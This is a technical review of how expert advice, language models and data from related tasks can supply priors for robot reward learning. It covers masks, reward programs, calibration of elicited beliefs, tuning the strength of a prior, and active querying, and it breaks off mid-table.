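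Advice improved performance in all four simulated tasks that Kunapuli and colleagues tested. In a 5 × 5 grid with four pits, the learner without advice never reached the goal more than half the time, while learners with advice came reasonably close to optimal behaviour. In a sailing task, the learner without advice eventually became optimal but needed more demonstrations. The researchers conclude that advice greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but they show the reduction only in learning curves and don't give a figure for it.

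The comparison favours advice in two ways. First, in the grid with pits, the state advice said that the goal should have the highest value and the pits lower values than other states, which almost fully describes the task. Second, the learner without advice assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, although the demonstrations were noisy. A softmax model might have performed better.

Advice was especially useful for states that the demonstrator never visited. In two of the tasks, advice about these states led to much better behaviour than guessing what the demonstrator would have done there. The researchers also tested imperfect advice by leaving out or altering 10% of the states it mentioned. Missing advice did less harm than incorrect advice, because good demonstrations could fill some of the gaps.

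## Taking the knowledge from language and language models

Kunapuli and colleagues' experts had to give their advice as comparisons between particular states or actions. A site manager is more likely to say "keep off the grass", without specifying which of the robot's measurements reveal grass or how long a detour is acceptable. An engineer can translate this instruction into a feature, a weight or a constraint by hand. Recent methods use a large language model for this translation. Such a model is a network trained on vast amounts of text that generates text or code in response to a prompt.

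The language model can interpret what a particular user said or add general knowledge that nobody stated, such as that wheeled robots fall down stairs. In both cases the learner gets a guess about the expert's beliefs, so any mistake in translation ends up in the prior.

### Marking the variables that matter

*Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, uses the language model only to identify which variables matter. The task is for a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table.

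1. A person demonstrates the task and gives an instruction ℓ, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 variables. It returns a mask m, with m_j = 1 if variable j matters and 0 if it doesn't. For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask marks six numbers, the positions of the hand and the laptop.
3. A neural network learns a reward r(s | ℓ), which takes both the state and the instruction as inputs, so one network can serve many preferences.
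4. During training, the learner adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each unmarked variable in turn and penalises any change in the reward.

The combined loss is

J = −Σ log p(τ | ℓ) + λ × average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) abs(r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)),

where s^(j) is the state s with variable j changed. The first term is the usual maximum-entropy loss, summed over demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

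The delivery robot example shows what the second term does. Suppose that all the grass at the demonstration site is sunny and everything else is shaded, and that the robot's cost has a weight w_U for sunny cells as well as w_G for grass. The ten choices now depend only on w_G + w_U, whose best-fitting value is 1.55. A learner with a penalty on squared weights would split this evenly, with 0.775 for each weight. At a new site, the pavement is sunny and the grass shortcut is shaded. The pavement costs 10 + 7.75 = 17.75 and the shortcut costs 6 + 3.1 = 9.1, so the robot crosses the grass.

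Suppose the manager has said "keep off the grass" and the mask marks grass but not sun. Adding a random amount to the sun variable changes a cell's cost by 0.39 on average. Over a pavement trip of ten cells, this adds up to 3.9, and multiplying by λ = 10 gives a penalty of 39. Training can remove the penalty without fitting the choices any worse, by moving w_U to 0 and w_G to 1.55. The pavement then costs 10 and the shortcut 12.2, so the robot stays off the grass. In a weighted sum like this, the masking term acts as a Laplace prior on the unmarked weights and does not penalise the marked ones.

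### When the mask is wrong

If the mask marked sun instead of grass, training would set w_G to 0 and w_U to 1.55. Training on the demonstrations wouldn't correct this, because they fit both versions equally well. If the mask marked neither, the penalty would shrink both weights, even though fitting the demonstrations requires a positive total. With λ = 1, the weights would add up to 1.32, not far below the right total. With λ = 10, both would be zero. Strong evidence can therefore outweigh a wrong mask when unmarked variables are penalised, but deleting those variables would always make both weights zero. If the mask marked both, the result would be the same as without a mask.

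Hwang and colleagues' baselines included deletion and a network that received the instruction as an input but used no mask. They ran both masking methods with masks from GPT-4o and with correct masks derived from the true preference. Each simulated preference assigned a weight of 1, −1 or 0 to each of five features, such as distance from the laptop. They scored the learned reward by the share of trajectory pairs it ranked in the same order as the true reward.

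With correct masks, both masking methods beat the unmasked baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty method kept its advantage. The baseline needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the penalty method to reach a similar score.

The researchers suspect that deletion failed because some masks removed variables that mattered. Their measurements support this only weakly. For clear instructions about a single feature, GPT-4o marked every relevant variable, and its only errors were marking irrelevant ones, which made up about 21% of the variables it marked. But the main experiment also included instructions about up to five features, where GPT-4o may have missed some relevant variables.

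### Using the demonstration to interpret the instruction

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without naming an object, or just "Table". To complete them, GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It proposes a complete instruction that would explain why the person departed from the shortest path. For example, if the hand swung wide of the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop".

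The proposals included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, with an average of 1.12 proposals per case. The table shows how this affected the masks.

| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Marked variables that were relevant | Relevant variables that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant variables from the masks, but may have missed slightly more of the relevant ones. On new preferences, the full method scored 21.4% higher than the baseline without masks or clarification. Part of that gain may come from training on the most accurate of five rounds of clarifications. The researchers also tested only six preferences, each about one object.

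For the real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then tested the learned rewards by using them to pick the best path from a recorded set for preferences not seen in training. Compared with the baseline without masks, the loss in true reward was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with correct ones. The masked reward also changed less when the researchers disturbed irrelevant variables, but it was trained to do this. The loss in true reward is better evidence, although it was measured by choosing among existing paths, not by having a robot plan its own.

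### Reward functions written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, let the language model write the entire reward function as a Python program. Their method searches for a program that gives high rewards to states from expert demonstrations and low rewards to other states:

1. The language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs.
2. The search scores each program for how well it separates expert states from the rest.
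3. It picks programs at random, favouring those with high scores, and shows the language model their code along with states they scored badly. The model writes a corrected version.
4. The search keeps the best programs, 20 in the standard settings, and repeats the process for up to 100 generations.
5. In some tasks, an agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour joins the non-expert examples for another round.

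The score comes from Fu and colleagues' adversarial method:

f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over other states of log(1 − D(s)),

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)) and π is the agent's policy. Suppose π(a | s) is 0.5 throughout. A program that gives expert states a reward of 2 and other states −2 scores −0.31, while one that gives every state 0 scores −1.50. The search picks programs with probability proportional to exp(f), so it is about 3.3 times as likely to develop the first program further.

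The prior is the language model's tendency to write some programs rather than others. Two programs for the delivery robot might be identical except that one penalises stairs. If neither the expert nor the non-expert examples include stairs, the programs get the same score, and the robot avoids stairs only if the model happened to write the penalty and the search happened to keep it. A program that the model never writes can't be chosen, much as a reward that needs a missing feature can't be learned. Strictly, this isn't a prior, because the model is given the demonstrations before it writes anything.

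Sapora and colleagues first tested the method on walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table shows the average true reward over five runs for agents trained in different ways. The adversarial baselines are Ho and Ermon's imitation method and Fu and colleagues' reward-learning method.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | Ho and Ermon, 10 demonstrations | Ho and Ermon, 200 | Fu and colleagues, 200 |
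|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did about as well as baselines given 200 demonstrations on the first three robots, and worse on the humanoid, which has the most state variables. The paper claims that GRACE needs less data but doesn't state how many demonstrations GRACE received in this test. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

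The second test used BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task and Ho and Ermon's method had 2,000, but GRACE did better on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other 4. On some tasks it also beat training on the true reward, for example reaching the right door in 99% of attempts rather than 74%. The true reward arrives only on success, while the generated programs often give partial credit for getting closer.

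This comparison favours GRACE in one respect, because its programs read a grid of codes for objects and colours, while the baseline had to learn from images. The language model may also have seen BabyAI's public code during training, so the researchers designed three new tasks. On one, no agent succeeded. On another, agents trained with GRACE's reward and with the true reward both succeeded 9% of the time. The true reward worked well only on the third, opening the door that matches a key, where agents succeeded 79% of the time with it and 35% with GRACE's reward. The evidence that a few demonstrations are enough is therefore strongest for tasks that the model may already have known.

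The third test covered three tasks in the clock app of AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The researchers had 12 demonstrations for setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks, and used 80% of them for training. Agents trained with the generated rewards were successful, according to a graph of the learning curves. The non-expert examples came from other apps, such as the calendar, so a program could have rejected most of them just by checking for the clock screen. The timer program instead compares the digits on the screen with the requested time, an approach that probably came more from the instruction and the model's general knowledge than from the examples.

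### What an engineer can check

Masked IRL and GRACE restrict the reward in different ways, which determines what an engineer can inspect. Masked IRL restricts which variables the reward may depend on, but the network can combine the marked ones in any way. GRACE considers only programs that the language model writes, though these may read any variable.

A mask is a short list of zeros and ones, so an engineer can easily check it for obvious errors. The prompt in *Masked IRL* includes a sample instruction to stay close to the table surface and a sample mask that marks the hand's horizontal position and the table's height but not the hand's own height. The mask may only illustrate the format, but it is clearly wrong for that instruction. However, checking the mask doesn't reveal how the network uses the marked variables. The network could reward the robot for approaching the laptop instead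 of avoiding it with the same mask. The penalty also covers only states on the demonstrated paths, so elsewhere the reward may still depend on unmarked variables.

Reading a GRACE program can reveal decisions that the demonstrations didn't determine. The timer program gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer has started. If it finds no number in the instruction, it defaults to one minute. An engineer can change either decision by editing a line. But code can be less clear than it looks. According to its comments, the published hopper program gives a bonus for negative values of two state variables, because expert states usually have them. In fact, the code penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, since a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Agents trained with GRACE still did well on this robot,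 so neither their scores nor their behaviour would have revealed the mismatch.

Nobody can directly inspect which programs the language model was unlikely to write. Sapora and colleagues report that, on a task with two doors, the programs often ignored which door the agent had to open first. They also report that adding a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors. But someone has to notice the omission before they can supply the example.

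### Turning a sentence into a prior on weights

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states a belief about how large a weight should be, which neither of the previous methods does. It learns from a person who corrects a robot by hand while saying what is wrong. For each feature, a language model returns whether the person's sentence concerns that feature, how much its reward weight should change, and how confident the model is.

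The first answer sets the width of a normal prior centred on the current weight, which is wide for features the sentence concerns and narrow for the others. The method treats the suggested change μ as a noisy measurement with variance σ², which is small when confidence is high. If the prior has variance v and the correction changes the feature's total by ΔΦ, the MAP estimate moves by

(σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/v + 1).

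Suppose someone pushes the delivery robot's path off two sunny grass cells and says "keep off the grass". Each feature changes by −2. Let the prior variance be 0.25 for grass and 0.0025 for sun, and let the language model suggest lowering the reward weight for grass by 1. The weight for grass then falls by 0.75 with medium confidence in the suggestion (σ² = 0.25), by 0.98 with high confidence (σ² = 0.01), and by 0.50 with very low confidence (σ² = 25), the same as with the push alone. The weight for sun falls by only about 0.005, but would also have fallen by 0.50 without the sentence.

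In a simulated arm task, using both the push and the sentence gave a weight error of 0.044, compared with 0.102 for the push alone. Using the language model only to pick the relevant features gave 0.100, so nearly all the improvement came from the suggested size of the change. In a driving task with a cone and a puddle, picking the features alone cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and the full method cut it to 0.08. Fifteen non-experts then taught a simulated car behaviour that the experimenters had shown them, and the full method learned more accurate weights than either the corrections or the sentences alone. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the suggested changes are right on average and that the stated confidence is meaningful.

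Several 2026 systems use a language model's judgements without attaching any uncertainty to them. *MLREF* (2026) uses the model to choose and weight reward components, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *SUN* (2026) uses the model to set starting weights according to each component's role in the task, before the robot has tried anything. Both design rewards for training a robot rather than inferring them from demonstrations. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, takes no weights from the language model and places a uniform prior on them.

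### How reliable the judgements are

The most direct tests of language models as a source of priors come from statistics rather than reward learning. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models for a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in a linear regression, such as the effect of floor area on house prices. They then fitted the regression to small samples and compared the results with those from standard priors centred on zero.

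For three problems with a known formula that the prompt didn't mention, the models gave every relevant weight the right sign and every irrelevant weight a mean of exactly zero. They were less accurate about the sizes of the weights. On 18 outside problems with 20 data points each, the language model's prior clearly improved predictions on 6 (by 1.7% to 7.4%), made little difference on 8, and made them worse on 4 (by 8.8% to 57%). These 18 tests used only a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

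One cause of the errors, which also matters for rewards, is that the models tended to report how a variable relates to the outcome on its own, not its effect with the other variables held fixed. At the site where all the grass is sunny, such a model might give both sun and grass a weight of 1.55. The robot would then count the same dislike twice, and the shortcut's cost would be 18.4 instead of 12.2.

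Asking a language model again doesn't help much. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. An engineer who treated the 20 answers as independent expert opinions would become very confident in the same mistake.

Zou and Liu also found that the knowledge depends on variable names. When they replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", the models defaulted to means at or near zero. This may explain why the hopper program reads like a list of statistical differences between expert and non-expert states. The program refers to its variables only by number, so the language model had little general knowledge to use.

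Language models' stated confidence is even less reliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Suppose a language model gives a stair cell a cost of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that errors are normal and centred on zero. If the stated standard deviation is right, the chance that the true cost is below 2, where the stairs become the better route, is about one in a billion. Coverage of 44% would mean that the true standard deviation is about 3.4 times the stated one, which raises the chance to about 4%. Coverage of 9% would mean that it is about 17 times the stated one, which raises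 the chance to about 36%. A planner that uses only the mean would avoid the stairs in all three cases, but the behaviour of one that asks for help when it is uncertain would differ greatly between them.

Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence by widening the intervals, using questions with known answers to decide how much. For rewards, the nearest equivalent is to compare the model's suggestions with weights that demonstrations have already settled, such as the robot's weight for grass. This works only if the model is about as wrong about stairs as it is about grass. Zou and Liu reduced the harm from bad priors by estimating the prior's width from the data, which relies on a similar assumption for any weight without data.

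Reward code written by language models shows a similar pattern, with sound choices of what matters but poor judgements of how much. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model's reward for a simulated walker. The model correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and height, but it added them up, while the benchmark's own reward multiplies them. A walker that stood still could therefore collect half of the maximum reward. The reward also fell when the walker went faster than 1 metre per second, which the task doesn't treat as a mistake. To provide a mask, a language model only has to choose the variables, which this one did correctly.

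## Setting the strength of the prior and testing the result

The site manager's prior on the grass weight has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation determines how many demonstrations it takes to outweigh the manager's prior. This value is hard for both people and language models to judge, so an engineer needs ways to set it, see where it matters, and test the learned function.

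### How much data it takes to overrule the expert

Suppose the robot's ten recorded choices become 100 in the same proportion, with 90 for the pavement and 10 for the grass. For n choices and a prior variance of v, the balance between data and prior that sets the MAP estimate of w_G is

n × (3.6 − 4 P(pavement)) = (w_G − 3) / v,

where v is 0.25 for the manager. The extra choices move the estimate from 2.11 to 1.59, close to the 1.55 that fits the data best.

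Near its peak, the posterior is roughly normal with variance 1 / (1/v + 16 n P(1 − P)), where P is the predicted chance of choosing the pavement. The standard deviation falls from 0.5 before any data to 0.41 after ten choices (0.40 without the approximation) and 0.09 after 100.

Multiplying both sides of the balance equation by v shows that the estimate depends only on the product of n and v. Halving the prior's standard deviation therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach the same estimate. The table gives the MAP estimate of w_G for three standard deviations, always with nine pavement choices for every grass choice.

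| Prior standard deviation | 10 choices | 100 choices | 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

A penalty of (λ/2)(w_G − 3)² has the same effect as this prior if λ = 1/v, which is 4 for the manager, and the training loss sums over the demonstrations. Many losses, including the guided cost learning loss, average over them instead, so the penalty does not weaken relative to the data as demonstrations are added. With λ = 4 and an averaged loss, the estimate is 2.90 whether there are ten choices or a million. An engineer who wants the penalty to act as a prior with an averaged loss has to divide it by the number of demonstrations.

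### Comparing the spread before and after

The stair weight w_S keeps its prior mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1 throughout. A simple check is to divide each weight's posterior standard deviation by its prior standard deviation. After 100 choices the ratio is 0.18 for grass and 1 for stairs, so the grass weight comes mostly from the demonstrations and the stair weight entirely from the expert.

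Checking how far the centre has moved also helps. After ten choices the ratio for grass is still 0.83, but the centre has moved by 1.8 prior standard deviations. When the centre moves that far and the spread hardly changes, the expert and the demonstrators probably disagree, and someone should find out why.

Checking each weight separately can miss ambiguity in how the weights combine. At the site where all the grass is sunny, the choices depend only on w_G + w_U, the sum of the weights for grass and sun. With independent priors of equal width and plenty of data, the posterior standard deviation of each weight falls to 0.71 of its prior value, but the difference between the two weights remains as uncertain as it was at the start. An engineer can find poorly determined combinations by looking for the directions in which the posterior covariance has shrunk least relative to the prior covariance.

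A correlated prior can also make the check look better than it should. Suppose the manager thinks that people who dislike grass also dislike stairs, and the engineer encodes this as a correlation of 0.8. The 100 grass choices then cut the standard deviation of w_S to 0.62 and lower its estimate from 5 to 2.75. The chance that stairs are the better route at the new site rises from 0.1% to about 11% only because of the assumed correlation, since none of the demonstrations went near a staircase.

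### Choosing the strength from the data

One way to choose a prior's width is to fit the weights on some of the demonstrations with several candidate widths and keep the width that best predicts the rest. Another is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the prior:

p(D | v) = ∫ p(D | w_G) N(w_G; 3, v) dw_G.

A narrow prior in the wrong place scores badly because the data are improbable under almost every weight it allows. A very wide prior also scores badly, because it puts most of its probability on weights that the data rule out. The table shows the results of both methods for the robot. The held-out score is the average log likelihood of 90 further choices, again split nine to one, after fitting to the original ten.

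| Prior standard deviation | Marginal likelihood of the ten choices | Held-out score per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.0017 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | −0.33 |

The narrowest prior scores poorly under both methods. The two widest priors have nearly the same held-out score because they lead to almost the same estimate, but the marginal likelihood is higher for a width of 2 than for a width of 10. With a single weight, either method does little more than measure how far the manager's 3 is from 1.55. Both are more useful when many weights share one width.

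*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) sets its kernel parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. This integral is hard to compute when every state has its own reward, so the method approximates the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak. For the robot's prior with standard deviation 0.5, the approximation gives a marginal likelihood of 0.0018 instead of 0.0017. A review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), describes adding a penalty on absolute values to stabilise this kind of optimisation.

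Neither method can set the width of the stair prior. No recorded choice depends on w_S, so with an independent prior both scores are the same for every width. Tuning one width for all the weights is therefore risky. The grass choices favour a standard deviation of about 2, and using that width for stairs raises the probability that w_S is below 2 from 0.1% to 6.7%, only because the manager was wrong about grass.

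### Estimating a prior from other tasks

Other tasks may provide evidence that the current one lacks. Suppose the delivery company has already learned stair weights of 4, 5, 6 and 7 at four other sites. Empirical Bayes fits a single normal prior to these weights, with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.3, and uses it at the next site. Under that prior, the chance that w_S is below 2 is 0.3%. But four sites are too few to estimate the mean and standard deviation precisely. A hierarchical model accounts for that uncertainty, and with a standard uninformative distribution over both, the chance rises to 4.7%.

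Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, develop the hierarchical approach for IRL. They treat each task's reward as a draw from an unknown prior and put a distribution, the hyperprior, over that prior. One of their algorithms draws many candidate priors, then uses each candidate to draw a reward and a consistency parameter for each task. It weights the candidates by how probable they make all the demonstrations.

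That soon takes too much computation. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn the weights θ_i for all tasks together, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ_i − θ̄‖² on each task, where θ̄ is the average of the current estimates. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on that average.

The test used a 9 × 9 grid and three simulated demonstrators who agreed about dirt, grass and lava but differed over gold and silver. The learner received 1,000 trajectories from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the third. With two trajectories from the third, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Learning from the third demonstrator alone took at least 50 trajectories, even in the best run. However, all three demonstrators used the same map, and the learner estimated a separate reward for each cell. It could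 therefore learn that a particular cell was bad, which would not help on a new map.

The strength of the penalty mattered most when data were scarce. Of the three values Gleave and Habryka tried, λ = 0.1 worked best. With few trajectories, results at 0.01 and 1 varied widely between runs, and they suspect λ = 1 made the learner too sensitive to the other two demonstrators' trajectories. By about 20 trajectories, all three values gave near-optimal results. It isn't clear whether the penalty weakens as data accumulate, because their printed loss sums over trajectories while the gradient averages over them.

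For neural networks, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting point from many earlier tasks. For each task they take a gradient step from the shared parameters θ using some of the demonstrations,

φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ),

and then adjust θ so that φ gives a high likelihood to that task's other demonstrations. Held-out likelihood thus shapes the prior itself, with whole tasks as the data. If the log likelihood is quadratic, a few steps from θ give the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks.

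Their harder test used first-person images of simulated houses and 1,004 training tasks. The table shows how often the learned reward led to success on new tasks after five demonstrations.

| Starting point | Fetching, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Trained to fit all earlier tasks at once | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
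| Trained to adapt quickly | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The overall success rates Xu and colleagues report for their method, 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, don't fit these figures. The mix of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72% and 80%. Their method still comes first in every column. Fitting all earlier tasks at once was worse than starting from a random initialisation, so pooling old demonstrations isn't a safe substitute for learning a prior. In a simpler navigation test, the random initialisation caught up once it had 20 demonstrations. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents a method meant to adapt to a new task from one demonstration by inferring a hidden variable that identifies the task.

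Sometimes the rewards for the earlier tasks are known, as when clinical notes in a hospital state the goal of treatment. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses such tasks to estimate the likelihood, without changing the prior. It estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward from what experts with similar known rewards did in similar situations, giving the closest matches the most weight, so it never has to solve the planning problem for a candidate reward. With few earlier tasks, the estimate can be crude. Suppose the robot has data from sites with grass weights of 1 and 2, where people take the pavement 50% and 98% of the time at the original fork. For a candidate weight of 1.5, averaging the two gives 74%, while the softmax model gives 88%.

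Mandyam and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis treatment with four earlier tasks. They compared it with AVRIL, a faster approximate form of Bayesian IRL, using both AVRIL's usual prior and a Gaussian prior fitted to the known rewards. With fewer than 1,000 samples from the new task, their method generally lost less value. AVRIL with the fitted prior gave erratic results, which Mandyam and colleagues attribute to the prior's large variance. Four tasks may have been too few to fit the prior well. The two methods also differ in both likelihood and inference method, so the comparison doesn't show that fitting a prior to related tasks is a bad idea.

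### A test procedure

An engineer can test a learned cost function in five ways before a robot uses it.

1. Score it on held-out demonstrations. Split them by site or by day, so that near-copies of a trip don't end up on both sides.
2. Plan with it in a changed environment. Xu and colleagues gave demonstrations in one arrangement of objects and tested the reward after moving them, because a network that had memorised the path would otherwise have passed.
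3. Run it on a separate set of rare cases, such as the slopes, underpasses and stairs from Milton Keynes, and count those errors separately.
4. Repeat the training with no prior, a weak one, a strong one and a deliberately wrong one.
5. Repeat it with several priors that the expert would consider plausible, and see whether any decision changes.

Rare cases should be counted separately because they barely affect averages. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator to rank three policies. The first drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. A score based on the largest gap in average features ranked the safe policy last, because its lane choices differed from the demonstrator's and lane features are active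 far more often than the collision feature. A score that used the posterior over rewards ranked all three correctly.

The deliberately wrong prior is a control. If a test gives the same result with the wrong prior as with the right one, it can't show that the expert's knowledge helped. Suppose the engineer centres the grass prior on 0 instead of 3, keeping the standard deviation at 0.5. The learned weight is then 1.30 after ten choices and 1.51 after 100. At the site where the robot can take a pavement of length 10 or a shortcut of length 4 with 4 grass cells, it crosses the grass at a weight of 1.30 and only just stays off it at 1.51. This control would have clarified Choi and Kim's grid results, where the true prior may have reduced the weight error mainly by shrinking the weights.

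Rerunning with plausible priors can turn a vague worry about the prior into a question the expert can answer. At the new site with stairs, the robot's route depends only on whether the prior mean for w_S is above 2. The manager therefore doesn't have to justify the figure of 5 and only needs to say whether avoiding a stair cell is worth a detour of more than 2.

### Reward error and lost value

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers measure error as either the distance between the learned and true rewards or the value lost by acting on the learned reward.

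A learned reward can differ greatly from the true one and still lead to equally good behaviour, as with the shaped courtyard. In a 5 × 5 grid, Mandyam and colleagues' method gave some cells the wrong reward but still directed the agent to the correct corner. A very small error can also lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose the true reward for each step of waiting is −0.01 and the learned reward is +0.01. The two differ by only 0.02 per step, but without discounting, a robot can earn more of the learned reward by never delivering the parcel.

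Value loss also depends on where the engineer measures it. If the true stair weight is 5 and the robot has learned 0, it loses no value at the old site but loses 9 at the new one. Value loss is therefore the better measure for the places where the robot will work, while reward error can reveal possible problems in places nobody has tested. Before comparing reward errors, the engineer should remove differences in scale and shaping that don't affect behaviour.

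### Asking for help where a mistake would cost most

On a real task nobody knows the true reward, but a posterior over rewards makes it possible to estimate how much value a policy might lose. Brown and Niekum sample rewards from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each one, and sort the losses from smallest to largest. The 95th percentile is the value at risk, a finance term for the loss that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. To allow for sampling error, they take a loss slightly further up the list, for example the 961st of 1,000 instead of the 950th. The formula for choosing this position assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of a random walk are not.

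On 200 random grids, Brown and Niekum's bound averaged 0.94 with a single demonstration, and the true loss was below the bound 98% of the time. An older theoretical guarantee gave 142.59 from the same demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But Brown and Niekum's bound depends on how consistent the demonstrator is assumed to be. It was often too low when demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time and the learner assumed β = 50.

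The ActiveVaR algorithm, from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), uses this quantity to choose what to ask.

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for the MAP estimate.
2. Compute the value at risk of that policy from each possible starting state.
3. Ask a person what to do in the state where it is highest, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
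4. Repeat until the value at risk is below a chosen limit everywhere.

An engineer can set the limit as a percentage of the best achievable value. With costs, that value is negative, so the engineer should take the percentage of its absolute value.

Earlier methods queried the states where the robot was least certain which action was right, even if the answer made little difference. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, such a method twice queried states next to a bad cell that the robot couldn't avoid anyway, while ActiveVaR went on to query a different feature. On a grid with few informative states, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. ActiveVaR also did better than random queries when a robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table, although those demonstrations were simulated.

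The robot can also show a planned path and ask the person to mark the bad parts. This suits stairs well, because nobody has to demonstrate anything dangerous. An earlier method for choosing such paths learned more from each question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose a path, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

Brown and colleagues used a uniform prior. With an informative prior, whether the robot asks depends on how narrow the prior is. Suppose the robot is at the new site and the prior on w_S is centred on 5. With a standard deviation of 3, the robot plans to take the pavement, but its value at risk is 5.8 because the stairs might be nearly harmless, so it asks. With a standard deviation of 1, the value at risk is zero and it doesn't ask. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the value at risk is again zero, and the robot goes down the stairs without asking.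 A prior that is too narrow therefore prevents the questions that could have corrected it.

### Choosing where people demonstrate

ActiveVaR chooses among states in one environment, so it cannot ask about stairs, which the robot's original site lacks. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among environments instead. They use the curvature of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights to measure how much a demonstration would reveal. If the curvature is zero along some direction, no amount of data from that environment can help determine the weights along it.

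For the robot's forks, the curvature for a weight is P(1 − P) times the square of the difference in that feature between the two routes. At the original fork, this is 1.44 per trip for grass and zero for stairs. At the new site, the shortcut has 3 stair cells, but the curvature is only 0.001 if w_S is 5, because the model predicts that nearly everyone will take the pavement. If the pavement there were 19 long instead of 10, people would be equally likely to take either route at w_S = 5, and the curvature would be 2.25. Ten walks would then cut the standard deviation of w_S from 1 to about 0.21, while ten walks with the shorter pavement would hardly change it. The shorter pavement is still a useful check on whether the expert is badly wrong, because almost everyone would take the stairs if w_S were actually 0.

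Villin and colleagues' algorithm starts with a warm-up that collects demonstrations from every available environment in turn. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose curvature is largest relative to what earlier demonstrations have provided, collects more demonstrations there, and refits the weights. After the warm-up, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

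In a test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm without its warm-up needed 20 trajectories to match the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The full algorithm caught up with that version after about 60 trajectories. The next table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, both for training environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree and for ones that differed unevenly.

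| How the learner chose environments | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
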